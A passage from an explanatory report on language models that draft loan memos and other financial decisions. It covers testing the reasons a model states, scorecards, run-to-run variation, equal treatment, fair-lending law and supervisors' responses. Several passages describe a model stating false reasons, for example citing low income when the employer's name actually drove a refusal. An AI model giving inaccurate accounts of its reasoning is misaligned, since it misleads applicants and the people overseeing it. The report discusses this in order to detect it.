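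The same Claude model therefore did badly on one test and almost perfectly on the other. The planted hints were artificial, and a model might leave one out because it wasn't needed to answer the question. Checking paired answers for contradictions detects only the crudest rationalizations. The models are also old by late-2026 standards, and neither test used credit files, so a bank can't take an error rate for its memos from either study and has good reason to measure its own.

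### Testing a stated reason

The sensitivity analysis that validators use can also test a stated reason. Suppose the memo gives debt payments of 38% of income as the reason for a refusal. The bank can change the figure to 30% in a copy of the file and run each version 200 times. If the refusal rate stays at 24%, debt probably wasn't the reason. If it falls to 12%, the difference is about three standard errors, so debt clearly matters. At the earlier price of 7.4 cents per run, the 400 runs cost about $30, and the bank can finish them well within the 30 days it has to send a notice.

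The edits need to be consistent across documents. If the bank changes the debt on the application form but leaves the old payments in the bank statements, the contradiction itself may affect the model's output.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe more systematic versions of this idea. LIME makes many small changes to the input and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP uses a method from game theory to divide the credit for an output among the inputs, averaging each input's effect over all combinations of the others. A file with ten relevant facts has $2^{10}$, or 1,024, combinations. Estimating the refusal rate for each with 200 runs would cost about $15,000 for one applicant, so the bank would have to test a sample of the combinations and accept a less precise estimate.

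These methods have known weaknesses even when the model's outputs are not random. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that explanations can misrepresent the model or change drastically after a small change in the data, and that there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) addresses disagreement among the possible measures.

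### Three difficult refusals

A model may refuse a weak application on every run but for varying reasons. One memo might stress debt and a short time in the job, and the next might stress irregular income and low savings. If the officer read the first memo, checked it against the file and refused on those grounds, the notice should give them, because other memos the bank might have generated played no part in the decision.

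The variation may also be harmless. If an applicant has six real weaknesses and each memo lists four of them, there are 15 possible lists. If all are equally likely, two runs will produce the same list one time in 15, even though every item on every list is true. However, a memo may omit the weakness that mattered most. The bank could reduce this risk by having the model assess a fixed list of factors each time, and by testing which of them change the refusal rate. It should not regenerate the reasons until it gets a set that looks uncontroversial, because those reasons would come from a memo that the bank did not use in its decision.

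Chance causes more trouble when it changes the decision itself. The example applicant was refused on a draw of 0.80 and would have been approved on a draw of 0.40. If the test above showed that lower debt cuts the refusal rate from 24% to 12%, debt was a real factor, but only part of the cause. As long as lower debt never turns another result into a refusal, it would have prevented

$$1 - \frac{0.12}{0.24} = 50\%$$

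of the refusals on this file. Running the unchanged file again would have avoided a refusal 76% of the time. An honest adviser would tell this applicant to apply again tomorrow before paying off any debt.

None of the provisions above mentions chance. Under Regulation B, the bank has a reasonable argument that "debt in relation to income" is accurate, since the model considered it and the bank doesn't have to explain how that factor affected the decision. The argument is weaker in Europe, because a random draw is part of "the procedure and principles actually applied", and a customer who doesn't know about it can hardly challenge it. Fixing the seed would make the refusal repeatable, but the seed would still be part of the cause. Sending files with split results to an underwriter, as suggested earlier, would help because the underwriter can give their own reasons.

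Conversely, a perfectly repeatable model can give a false explanation. Suppose a bank uses greedy decoding on a batch-invariant server, and the model rejects an applicant on every run, listing low income as the reason. When the bank raises the income in the file by a fifth, the output stays the same, but when it removes the name of the applicant's employer, the model approves the application. Every replay of the original file will produce the same inaccurate notice, which would fail Regulation B while passing any test of identical outputs.

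Repeatability makes a false stated reason easier to find, because each edited file needs one run instead of 200. The bank should still try several edits, since any change to the prompt can alter the result of a nearly tied decision for reasons unrelated to income or employer.

### Letting a scorecard decide

The usual remedy is to keep the model out of the decision. It extracts a few facts from the payslips and statements, and a fixed scorecard converts them into points. Suppose the bank approves applicants who reach 60 points, and the example applicant gets 55.

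| Factor | Extracted value | Applicant's points | Average for applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments as a share of income | 38% | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| Time in current job | 7 months | 7 | 12 | 5 |
| Missed payments in two years | None | 17 | 16 | None |
| Savings | 4 months of expenses | 19 | 15 | None |
| Total | | 55 | 61 | |

The commentary to Regulation B lets a lender choose reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, then reporting the largest shortfalls. Here, those are debt and time in the job. The same facts always produce the same decision and the same reasons, and the reasons are true because the scorecard used only the factors being compared. The bank can also calculate what would have changed the result, which is the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested.

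The randomness and the errors move to the extraction step. Suppose the scorecard awards 20 points instead of 12 when debt payments are no more than 36% of income. The applicant pays $1,178 a month on debts and earns $3,400, so the correct share is 35% and the total should be 63 points, enough for approval. But the model misread the income as $3,100, which raised the share to 38% and lowered the total to 55 points. The notice still names a factor that the scorecard scored, so on a literal reading it may comply with the commentary, but the refusal is based on the wrong income.

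An applicant can't notice the missing $300 from the phrase "debt in relation to income" alone, but could correct it in a phone call if the notice also said that the bank used a monthly income of $3,100. Regulation B doesn't require banks to disclose that figure, but Colorado's law will. Under the European ruling, customers should also learn which of their data the company used. Banks elsewhere would be sensible to print the extracted values anyway.

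Errors add up across fields. If the model reads each field correctly 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all four fields will be right for 96% of applicants. With 20 fields, that falls to 82%. Extracting everything twice and comparing the results would catch most random misreadings, but it would miss consistent ones, such as always taking gross pay for net pay. A person therefore has to check some of the values against the documents.

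The design works only if the model extracts facts rather than judgments. A model that fills in a field such as "income stability: low, medium or high" is making a credit judgment. The notice would then list income stability as the reason, and the bank would again have to ask why the model chose "low". Fields such as date of hire or lowest monthly income in the past year avoid this problem.

The scorecard also leaves out any information it has no field for. If an applicant encloses a landlord's letter saying a missed payment was a clerical mistake, an officer or a language model could take it into account, but the scorecard can't. Some banks will want to add a memo for borderline scores. Under the commentary's rule for grey bands, the reasons for a refusal at that stage must come from both the scorecard and the judgment, so the memo brings back the earlier difficulty for the applications most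 likely to need an explanation.

The model also should not be free to write the refusal letter, because it could add a plausible reason that the scorecard did not use. A simple program can insert the reasons from a fixed list, leaving the model to write at most the greeting and the instructions for making a complaint.

### Accuracy, performance and use to the customer

A scorecard may also predict repayment less well than a more complex model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that supervisors should acknowledge this trade-off openly. They find it ironic that, under existing guidance on model risk, a model that nobody can explain gets a higher risk rating, which makes explaining it more important. They propose letting firms use some models that fall short of the normal standard of explainability, provided that the shortfall is limited and the models perform clearly and significantly better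 than simpler ones. In return, firms would accept safeguards such as frequent repeatability testing, monitoring, human oversight and readiness to stop using the model quickly. These views are their own, not those of the BIS.

Repeatability testing would help guard against the refusal that depended on a draw of 0.80, but not against the model that always gives the same false reason. A waiver of this kind also covers only the supervisor's expectations. Regulation B still entitles the applicant to specific reasons, however well the model predicts defaults, so a waiver suits internal uses, such as setting aside money for bad loans, better than refusing a customer.

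Others would judge an explanation mainly by what the customer can do with it. Górski argues that technical explanations often give customers "a regulatory fiction", because a list of weights complies with the law on paper but means nothing to a layperson. He compares the bank to a judge, whose written judgment has to connect the facts to the law in a convincing argument but doesn't have to report which neurons fired. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), an interview study, similarly found that whether explanations are usable in practice depends on how easy they are to understand, while its interviewees treated accuracy and compliance as basic requirements for any system.

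Górski is right that a customer can't use a list of weights, but the comparison with a judge is less convincing for a sampled model. A judge who has written a reasoned refusal won't usually write an equally reasoned approval of the same application an hour later, while the example model would do so most of the time. If a model can justify either result, a good justification is weak evidence that the result was right. Giving such a justification also departs from the American rule, which requires lenders to state the factor they actually considered, even if that factor is the age of a car and the customer can't make sense of it.

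An explanation usually has to be accurate to be useful. A customer who is told that debt was the problem may spend a year paying it off, only to be refused again because the model was actually reacting to the employer's name. The bank can check its advice before giving it by making the suggested change in the file and measuring how much the approval rate rises. A bank that refuses people on a single run of a sampled model should be willing to send them a letter that accurately reports the result, such as "With debt payments at 30% of your income, our system would have refused you 12% of the time instead of 24%."

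## Equal treatment: when identical customers get different answers

Even an accurate refusal letter won't satisfy an applicant if a colleague with the same salary, debts and savings got the loan. Equal treatment requires the same outcome for customers in the same relevant circumstances. Checking it means comparing different customers, rather than repeated runs on one customer's file as in a repeatability test.

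A model that gives repeatable answers can still treat two customers with the same finances unequally, because differences in their names, payslip layouts and cover letters produce different prompts. With greedy decoding on a batch-invariant server, it could approve one customer on every run and refuse the other on every run. If it instead samples its answers and approves each file on 55% of runs, the customers have the same chance of a loan but will often get different results.

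### How often two runs disagree

To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the model either approves a file, with probability $p$, or refuses it. Two independent runs disagree if the first approves and the second refuses, which has probability $p(1-p)$, or the other way round, which is equally likely. The total is

$$2p(1-p).$$

If the model approves a file 90% of the time, two runs on that file will disagree 18% of the time. At a 55% approval rate, disagreement rises to 49.5%, close to the maximum of 50%. To keep disagreement below 1%, the model would have to give the same recommendation on about 99.5% of runs.

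The bank could run each file 11 times and follow the majority. The vote approves the loan if at least six runs do, which has probability

$$q = \sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k} p^k (1-p)^{11-k}.$$

Two such votes on equivalent files disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$.

| Chance of approval on one run | Two single runs disagree | Two 11-run votes disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 0.06% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 6.6% |
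| 62% | 47% | 33% |
| 55% | 49.5% | 46% |

Voting helps least in the closest cases. At a 90% approval rate, the average vote has 9.9 approvals, well above the six needed. At 55%, the average is only 6.05, with a standard deviation of 1.65, so the vote still goes against the applicant 37% of the time. Reducing disagreement below 2% for that file would take about 540 runs and cost $40 at the earlier price.

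Voting can also widen the gap between two equivalent customers. If rewording a letter lowers the chance of approval from 55% to 45%, the applicant with the original wording has a 10-percentage-point advantage on a single run. With 11 runs, the chances become 63.3% and 36.7%, an advantage of nearly 27 points, and with 540 runs the advantage reaches 98 points. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), describes the same limit in people. Combining 12 underwriters' assessments of one risk would remove their random scatter but leave the bias they share.

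### A fixed answer to a close case

Greedy decoding has the same effect as taking a majority vote over unlimited runs. For the borderline file with scores of 2 for approve and 1.9 for decline, the model would recommend approval 52% of the time at temperature 1. With greedy decoding, it recommends approval on every run, and nothing in the memo shows how close the decision was. If the colleague's letter puts the same facts in a different order and this changes the gap from 0.1 to −0.1, the colleague gets a refusal on every run. Rerunning either file would not reveal the inconsistency, because each would get the same recommendation again.

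Priest's *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) measured how often rewording a complaint changes a model's decision. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrote 1,000 American consumers' complaints about financial firms in 36 styles, varying the writer's apparent age, location, education and social status, with instructions to keep every fact. Each model then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 3.8% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, which ran at temperature zero, and 6.3% of the time with GPT-5-mini.

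Those rates look low partly because few complainants got money. GPT-4o-mini awarded it in 8.6% of cases. If it had awarded money at random at that rate, two versions of the same complaint would have received different decisions 2 × 0.086 × 0.914, or 15.7%, of the time. The actual disagreement rate was about a quarter of that. All of the disagreement came from about 15% of complaints, for which two versions disagreed roughly 26% of the time. The rest got the same decision about money in every style.

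Wording doesn't explain all of this, because GPT-4o-mini changed 2.8% of its decisions when given identical texts on a later day, even at temperature zero. Some rewrites also altered the facts. Two other models checked a sample and flagged material changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of it, but excluding the flagged rewrites barely reduced GPT-4o-mini's disagreement. When Priest rewrote each complaint in three standard styles and took a majority vote, disagreement fell only from 4.1% to 3.6%, which could be due to chance.

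### Is a stable arbitrary answer fairer than a random one?

Older statistical models have a similar problem, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Equally accurate models can give different predictions for the same person (*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, 2026). *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) measures this by self-consistency, the chance that two randomly chosen models from such a group give the same output. With two possible outcomes, self-consistency is one minus the disagreement formula above, where $p$ is now the share of models that approve the applicant.

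*Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) describes classifiers trained on student data with different random seeds. After a correction meant to make them fairer between groups, the predictions were consistent across seeds for roughly half of the students, but for 20% they were comparable to a coin flip. A school that adopted one of these classifiers would get the same prediction for a student every time, but for those 20% the prediction would depend on which seed the developer had chosen. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) makes the same point about fixed models in general.

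The case for stability is that people can plan around a stable answer and challenge it. If the model always refuses applicants with a certain payslip layout, someone can discover the pattern and the bank can correct it. A random refusal leaves no pattern to find in a single file. Randomness also makes advice unreliable, since an applicant who follows it may still be refused by chance. Kahneman, who studied inconsistent pricing in insurance, said on Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds* that the customer faces "a lottery that the customer has not signed up for." In an interview with UBS, he said that a premium that depends on which underwriter handles the file "violates fairness".

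The case for randomness begins with applicants who are equally good risks. If a model ranks one of two such applicants higher because of the order of words in a letter, a fixed setting will always favour that person, whereas a lottery gives both a chance. This matters more when many lenders use the same model. If ten lenders each refuse an applicant with an independent probability of 45%, the chance that all ten refuse is about 0.03%. If all ten use the same model with the same prompt and greedy decoding, an applicant arbitrarily refused by one is refused by all. Some philosophers argue that a single arbitrary refusal usually wrongs nobody, and that the real harm is systematic exclusion. They favour choosing at random among equally good models so that the same people aren't refused everywhere.

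That argument is persuasive for the market as a whole but weaker for a single bank. Lotteries make most sense when places are scarce, and a bank can usually lend to both colleagues. As explained earlier, the model's 55% does not measure the applicant's merit, but the bank could use it as a signal to ask for another document or offer a smaller loan. Lenders that use different models and policies would also protect applicants from being refused everywhere, without any lender deciding by chance.

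### Telling chance from bias

When one of two equivalent customers gets a loan and the other doesn't, the cause may be random variation, where both had the same chance of approval, or bias, where their chances differed. The two are easy to confuse because the outcome is the same.

Suppose the model approves applicants from one group 67% of the time and equally qualified applicants from another group 62% of the time. Two applicants from the first group would get different results 44% of the time, compared with 46% for one applicant from each group, so the rate of disagreement is almost useless for finding discrimination. Comparing the groups' approval rates works, but the bank would need about 730 similar applicants from each group for the gap to reach two standard errors.

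Priest found reliable but small differences between groups. Complaints written in older, college-educated and higher-status styles did slightly better, but on the 1,000 complaints every gap in the monetary award rate was under half a percentage point. When Priest added 2,000 complaints from an earlier stage, the largest gap was 0.84 percentage points, between the high-status and low-status styles. The low-status rate was 8.3% lower than the high-status rate, which could matter to a firm that handles millions of complaints.

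Rewriting every complaint in a single plain style cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its status gap by 87%, but did not make individual decisions more stable. The same rewriting reversed two of the gaps in a third system, Jev, which returns probabilities instead of a single label.

Decoding settings affect how bias appears. Suppose changing only the applicant's name moves the gap between the approve and decline scores from 0.01 to −0.01. At temperature 1, this lowers the chance of approval by half a percentage point, and the bank would need about 80,000 runs of each version of the application to detect it. Greedy decoding changes the approval to a refusal, so one run of each version is enough. If the score gaps across all files are spread evenly around zero, the average harm is about the same under both settings, but greedy decoding concentrates it on the few people whose outcomes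 are reversed, while sampling spreads it across many people whose chances fall slightly.

As with the edits that test a stated reason, a single changed decision doesn't prove much. The bank would have to swap names in many borderline files and check whether the decisions mostly change in the same direction.

### What the law reaches

American fair-lending law targets differences connected to protected traits. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.4 General rules*, part of Regulation B, a lender may not treat applicants differently because of race, sex, age or another prohibited basis. For example, a lender may not relax its credit standards for a white applicant but not for a "similarly situated" minority applicant. Such disparate treatment is illegal even without conscious intent, so a bank can't defend itself by saying that nobody meant the model to react to surnames.

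A random number is not a prohibited basis, so a difference caused only by random sampling shouldn't count as disparate treatment. The bank may still have to prove the cause. Different treatment on a prohibited basis is unlawful if the lender has no legitimate reason for it or if the stated reason is a pretext, and a court might well doubt a bank that attributes the difference to random sampling. Stored seeds would help the bank show the cause, as would repeated runs of both files with the names swapped.

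Federal law has become much narrower on disparate impact, where a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group without a legitimate justification. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability wherever possible. A year later, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed it from Regulation B, where it had been since 1977. The CFPB argued that the Act's wording prohibits discrimination on certain grounds but doesn't mention the effects of a lender's policies. Opponents replied that courts had long accepted disparate-impact claims, and that these claims matter particularly for AI credit models, where intent is hard to prove.

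The CFPB's final rule narrowing the disparate-impact and discouragement standards under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act took effect on 21 July 2026, and it is unclear whether courts will agree with it (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). On 29 October, two organizations challenged the CFPB's rule in a Massachusetts federal court (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). It was the second such suit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

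For now, an applicant's legal options depend on the type of loan. If a model marks down applications written in a style more common among one ethnic group, a mortgage applicant can still bring a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 allows such claims. An applicant for a personal loan must rely on state law or show disparate treatment, for example that the bank deliberately used writing style as a stand-in for ethnicity.

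Insurance law comes closer to prohibiting random differences. American states typically ban unfair discrimination between people in the same class who present essentially the same risk, whether or not a protected trait is involved. An insurer could break such a law if its model quoted $900 to one driver and $1,100 to another with the same record, even if the difference came only from sampling. For many products, insurers must also charge the rates they have filed with the state, which leaves little room for a model to vary the price.

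The rules on investment advice allow more variation. Under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, a broker needs a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation is in the particular customer's best interest. Two customers with the same profile can receive different recommendations if both meet that standard. A broker should therefore count unsuitable recommendations instead of differing ones. If one in 200 of a model's recommendations is unsuitable, 10,000 customers will receive about 50 unsuitable recommendations, even if the typical one is excellent.

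### People vary too

A common defence of sampled models is that the people they assist or replace are also inconsistent. The best-known evidence comes from *Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Two of the three ran a noise audit at an insurance company, in which professionals independently judged the same cases. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), the median difference was 55% between two underwriters' prices for the same policy and 43% between two claims adjusters' payouts for the same claim. The three also asked 828 executives how much variation they would expect in expert judgments, and the median answer was 10%.

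The percentage is the gap between two figures divided by their average. In an example from Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem*, quotes of $9,500 and $16,700 differ by 55%. Customers rarely notice such differences because they see only one quote. But *Noise*, an article by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues that preceded the book, describes a longtime customer of a financial firm who accidentally sent the same file to two offices, received very different quotes and took the business to a competitor.

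Sibony said in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise* that algorithms eliminate noise because an unchanged algorithm gives the same judgments every time. That is true of a scorecard but not of a language model that samples its output, so using such a model brings back some of the variation that firms adopted algorithms to remove.

It is hard to tell from these figures whether sending cases to an underwriter brings back as much variation. The audit measured differences in price, while most tests of language models count changed decisions. It also compared different people, some of whom always charge more than others. Rerunning one model is more like asking one underwriter again on another day, which the 55% doesn't measure. A bank could make a fair comparison by giving the same 50 files to several underwriters and to repeated runs of the model. It should do this before it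 sends every close case to an underwriter, who can phone the applicant with a question but might only replace the model's random variation with their own.

One of the three main replies to the defence is that a flawed model can affect every customer, while careless underwriters affect only their own customers. But scale also makes the model easier to test, because rerunning it takes little effort, whereas an underwriter asked to price the same file 300 times would notice the repetition.

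Another reply is that a model's mistakes are correlated. Underwriters tend to misjudge files in different ways, so an applicant can try elsewhere. A model that misreads seasonal income will probably misread it for every seasonal worker. This is an argument against relying on one model, whether or not the bank samples from it.

The last reply is that customers can resubmit until they succeed, much as the loan officer in an earlier example could rerun a file until the model produced a favourable memo. A weak applicant whom the model approves on 10% of runs has a 41% chance of at least one approval in five attempts. Someone could try the same thing with human underwriters, but it takes longer than resubmitting an online form that returns a decision in 30 seconds, and the second underwriter may see the first one's notes.

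Resubmission can also turn random variation into unequal treatment. Suppose two colleagues each have a 55% chance of approval per application. One accepts the first refusal, while the other knows to apply up to three times, which raises the chance of approval to 91%. If people with more education or free time are more likely to try again, the results will favour them even though the model treats every file alike. Greedy decoding doesn't prevent this, because an applicant with a close case can reword the letter and may get a different answer. The bank can prevent it by returning the stored decision until the applicant's circumstances change. To recognize a repeat application, the bank has to compare facts such as income and debts, since the wording may change.

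## How financial supervisors have responded to generative AI

By December 2026, few financial supervisors had written rules specifically for generative models, and fewer still had addressed output that varies between runs. American banking agencies excluded generative AI from their model risk guidance, SR 26-2, in April 2026, and the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for it in November. British and European authorities mostly applied existing rules. Hong Kong's securities regulator wrote specific duties for language models, including a test with reworded prompts.

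### Questions in American bank examinations

In June 2026, people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking about AI in routine examinations, and one source said the subject came up in every examination. *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), The Financial Express' version of the story, reports that examiners asked banks to map out how they use AI in higher-risk work such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. They also asked about client data, vendors and their subcontractors, human oversight, and "kill switches" that turn a system off.

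Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, writes that banks must identify who can step in when a system fails and show how they would leave a vendor whose system had been compromised. Examiners have no rulebook for AI, so they are extending their existing tools for model risk, vendors and consumer protection to cover it.

None of the reported questions is about whether a model repeats its output, but a bank that uses a model to write loan memos would have to discuss variation to answer some of them properly. If an examiner asks what limits the bank has put on the model, the bank would do better to report how often recommendations changed in 300 reruns and how it handles files with split results than to say that it set the temperature to zero.

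By October, regulators' questions had shifted further toward security. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that American regulators were asking whether banks use Chinese-developed technology, whether they use agents in cyber defence, and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems.

In April, the three agencies behind SR 26-2 promised to ask for public comment on how banks use AI, including generative models and agents. According to The Financial Express, such a request creates no rules, but the agencies can use the comments to decide whether to act. A month later, the law firm Goodwin published *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), whose title suggests that the firm took an OCC risk report as a sign of coming guidance. According to Tolomia, the request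 was still only a plan in early July. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), in which Newsroom America describes the OCC's November framework, doesn't mention the request.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has argued for less oversight of some firms and some uses of AI. Tolomia reports that Bowman asked in May whether the existing guidance was "fit for the future". Randall (2026), in *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms*, reports that Bowman called on regulators in July to scale back oversight requirements for smaller institutions. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reports that she also favours a lighter touch for low-risk uses of AI. A tool that drafts internal emails would presumably qualify, but a loan memo that the officer nearly always follows would be harder to call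 low-risk, even at a small bank.

### A higher bar for criticism

In August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation made it harder for examiners to criticize banks. The new standards tell examiners to focus more on material financial risks and less on process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*.

This probably weakens federal pressure to keep complete logs. An examiner who finds that a bank didn't record the reasoning effort for its loan memos may now have to connect that gap to a financial risk. Variation in the memos could be difficult to criticize for the same reason. Suppose rerunning a year's files would replace 2,000 of the approved applicants with 2,000 the bank had refused, who are equally likely to repay. The bank's expected losses would be the same, although 4,000 people would get a different decision.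 Those applicants would have to rely on consumer law, such as Regulation B, which the agencies' standards for criticism don't change.

Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap the higher bar, warning that it could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks.

State authorities are also moving in a different direction from the federal agencies. State bank regulators supervise about 79% of American banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The federal agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, but later in September state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite course (Pape, 2026, *AGs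 warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). A state-chartered bank could therefore face more detailed questions about its loan memos from its state examiner than from a federal one.

### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

On 4 November 2026, the OCC published a framework for examiners who review banks' use of "super intelligence". The term covers ordinary AI. The OCC defines it as the technologies that American law already calls artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", and cites Executive Order 14434, which appeared in the Federal Register on 2 October. The model that writes the bank's loan memos therefore meets the definition, whether or not it is better at lending than the officer.

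The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), describes the framework as support for the agency's examiners. The framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks and contains no enforceable standards. Newsroom America reports that banks don't have to use it to assess themselves. Most will probably read it anyway, because it shows what an examiner may ask about.

The framework partly fills the gap that SR 26-2 left. The OCC says that the model risk principles still apply to conventional models, and that the new document is more applicable to generative and agentic ones. The framework's list of business activities starts with credit decisions. It has sixteen components, grouped into six pillars. The last column of the table below contains example questions for the loan memo, which did not come from the OCC.

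| Pillar | What it covers | A possible question about the loan memo |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | May the model recommend refusal, or only summarize the file? |
| Risk | What happens if an output isn't fit for purpose | Can the bank find and reverse a wrong refusal? |
| Control | How the bank prevents unsafe or inappropriate actions | Must the officer approve the decision before the customer hears it? |
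| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Who would notice if the refusal rate doubled? |
| Resilience | How the bank handles failures | What happens on the day the vendor withdraws the model? |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls keep working | Can the bank show which memo the officer read? |

The OCC suggests judging a system's risk by its possible consequences, how much decision-making the bank hands over to it, and how closely people oversee it, more than by how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. So sampling wouldn't by itself make a system high-risk. The same variation in output could be harmless in a drafting tool but serious in one that recommends refusing loans.

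Examiners also shouldn't treat generative AI as a separate category of risk. If a model misreads incomes and the bank lends to people who can't repay, the result is credit risk. If the model adds a false reason to a refusal letter, the result is compliance risk. This lets banks fit generative models into their existing systems, but it could also scatter the evidence of a fault. A single fault in the loan memos might appear as a few bad loans in one department's figures and a few customer complaints in another's.

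The OCC disclosed that it had prepared the framework with the help of super intelligence and that a human had reviewed, edited and approved the content.

### What the framework offers on variable output

The OCC comes closest to addressing sampling in the model risk management component of its framework. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), some of the usual model risk principles may be useful for developing, validating and monitoring AI systems. But a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of this work to a use's possible consequences, its rate of change, its non-determinism, and its reliance on a vendor's model or a continuously updated one.

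An American banking supervisor has thus named non-determinism as a reason to validate a model differently, but not to reject it. The wording doesn't specify what the bank should change. A single run reveals less about a sampled model than about a scorecard, so a bank would adapt poorly if it did fewer conventional tests on the grounds that they don't suit a sampled model. Running each test file many times would make up for the difference. Banks that rely on vendors also have reason to test more often, since an annual validation could miss a fault that lasts a month.

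The component on performance monitoring suggests that banks can set their alarm thresholds according to "expected variability". Suppose the bank reruns 200 stored test files every week, and normally 5% of the recommendations differ from the previous week's. An alarm that sounds at the first difference would go off practically every week, because the chance of 200 files with no change is

$$0.95^{200} \approx 0.00004.$$

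A more useful alarm would allow for the usual ten changes. If files change independently, the number of changes has a standard deviation of about 3, so an alarm set at 20 changes would sound by chance about once every seven years. If the true rate of change doubled to 10%, the alarm would sound in slightly more than half of all weeks, and the bank would probably notice within a month.

Morrison Foerster reports that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance. Rare events need a different monitoring method. If one memo in 1,000 gave another customer's income, about 100 applicants would be affected at 100,000 files a year, but a reviewer who read 300 randomly chosen memos would have about a 74% chance of seeing none of the errors. A program that compares the income in every memo with the figure on the application could catch most of these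 errors as they happen. The OCC's suggestion of real-time monitoring supports this kind of check.

How rigorous, frequent and independent testing should be depends on how important the use is. The OCC places testing in the assurance pillar, which concerns evidence that controls continue to work and also includes documentation and auditability, vendor risk, and internal audit. A bank can provide this evidence with stored logs, test results and records of overrides, without regenerating an old memo.

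The framework also treats logs as something to control. Under data governance, a bank may consider the new data that a system creates through prompts, outputs and logs, as well as the data it receives. The privacy component covers data minimisation, retention and deletion. A bank that kept every prompt indefinitely in response to the documentation component could therefore face questions under the privacy component.

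### Hong Kong and Singapore

Hong Kong has the most specific guidance on variation in model output. In a circular of 12 November 2024, the Securities and Futures Commission set out what it expects from licensed firms that use generative language models in their regulated business. It treats investment recommendations, advice and research for clients as high-risk uses. For these, it expects firms to validate and monitor the model, have a person check the output for factual accuracy before a client receives it, and test whether the output is robust to changes in the prompt's wording. The circular isn't legislation, but the firms it covers need the regulator's licence to operate.

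The test with reworded prompts addresses a problem that remains even when software is deterministic. Nicholson and Priest found that models at temperature zero can respond differently to two wordings of the same request. Two clients with the same savings and plans should get essentially the same advice if one asks "Is this fund too risky for me?" and the other asks "Can I afford to put money in this fund?"

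A broker running this test should compare pairs of reworded prompts with pairs of identical ones. If the model's advice differs in 14% of the reworded pairs and 10% of the identical pairs, only about 4 percentage points come from the rewording, and the rest is sampling or numerical variation. The broker would need about 530 pairs of each kind for a gap of that size to reach two standard errors. A broker that tested only reworded prompts might spend weeks improving how it handles phrasing, when lowering the temperature or showing clients a range of answers would help more.

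The circular doesn't require identical text or a seed. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises banks, took a similar approach in its August 2024 circular on generative AI and consumer protection. It expects a person to stay in control of decision-making during the early stages of customer-facing use, so that outputs are accurate and don't mislead customers.

A December 2024 information paper on AI model risk from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, explicitly lists reproducibility and auditability among the standards that banks set for developing AI. The paper is based on a review of banks' practices. It describes good practice and creates no legal duty. Because it pairs the two words and applies them to the development stage, reproducibility seems to mean that an outsider can follow how the bank built and tested the model. Like the Canadian guideline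 E-23, the paper is more about replication than about repeating the answer each customer received.

In November 2025 the authority proposed broader guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions and invited public comment. The draft covers generative AI and agents, and it proposes a 12-month transition period. The proposed controls include evaluation and testing, human oversight, monitoring and change management, in proportion to the risk. For a bank that rents its model, change management will probably take more work than any rule about sampling, because vendors replace models so often.

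### The United Kingdom and the European Union

British supervisors mostly apply existing rules that don't mention generative AI. The Prudential Regulation Authority applies SS1/23 to models regardless of their technology. The Financial Conduct Authority has said it doesn't plan to write extra rules for AI. It relies on existing ones such as the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It also runs AI Live Testing, in which firms try out AI systems in real markets with the regulator's support.

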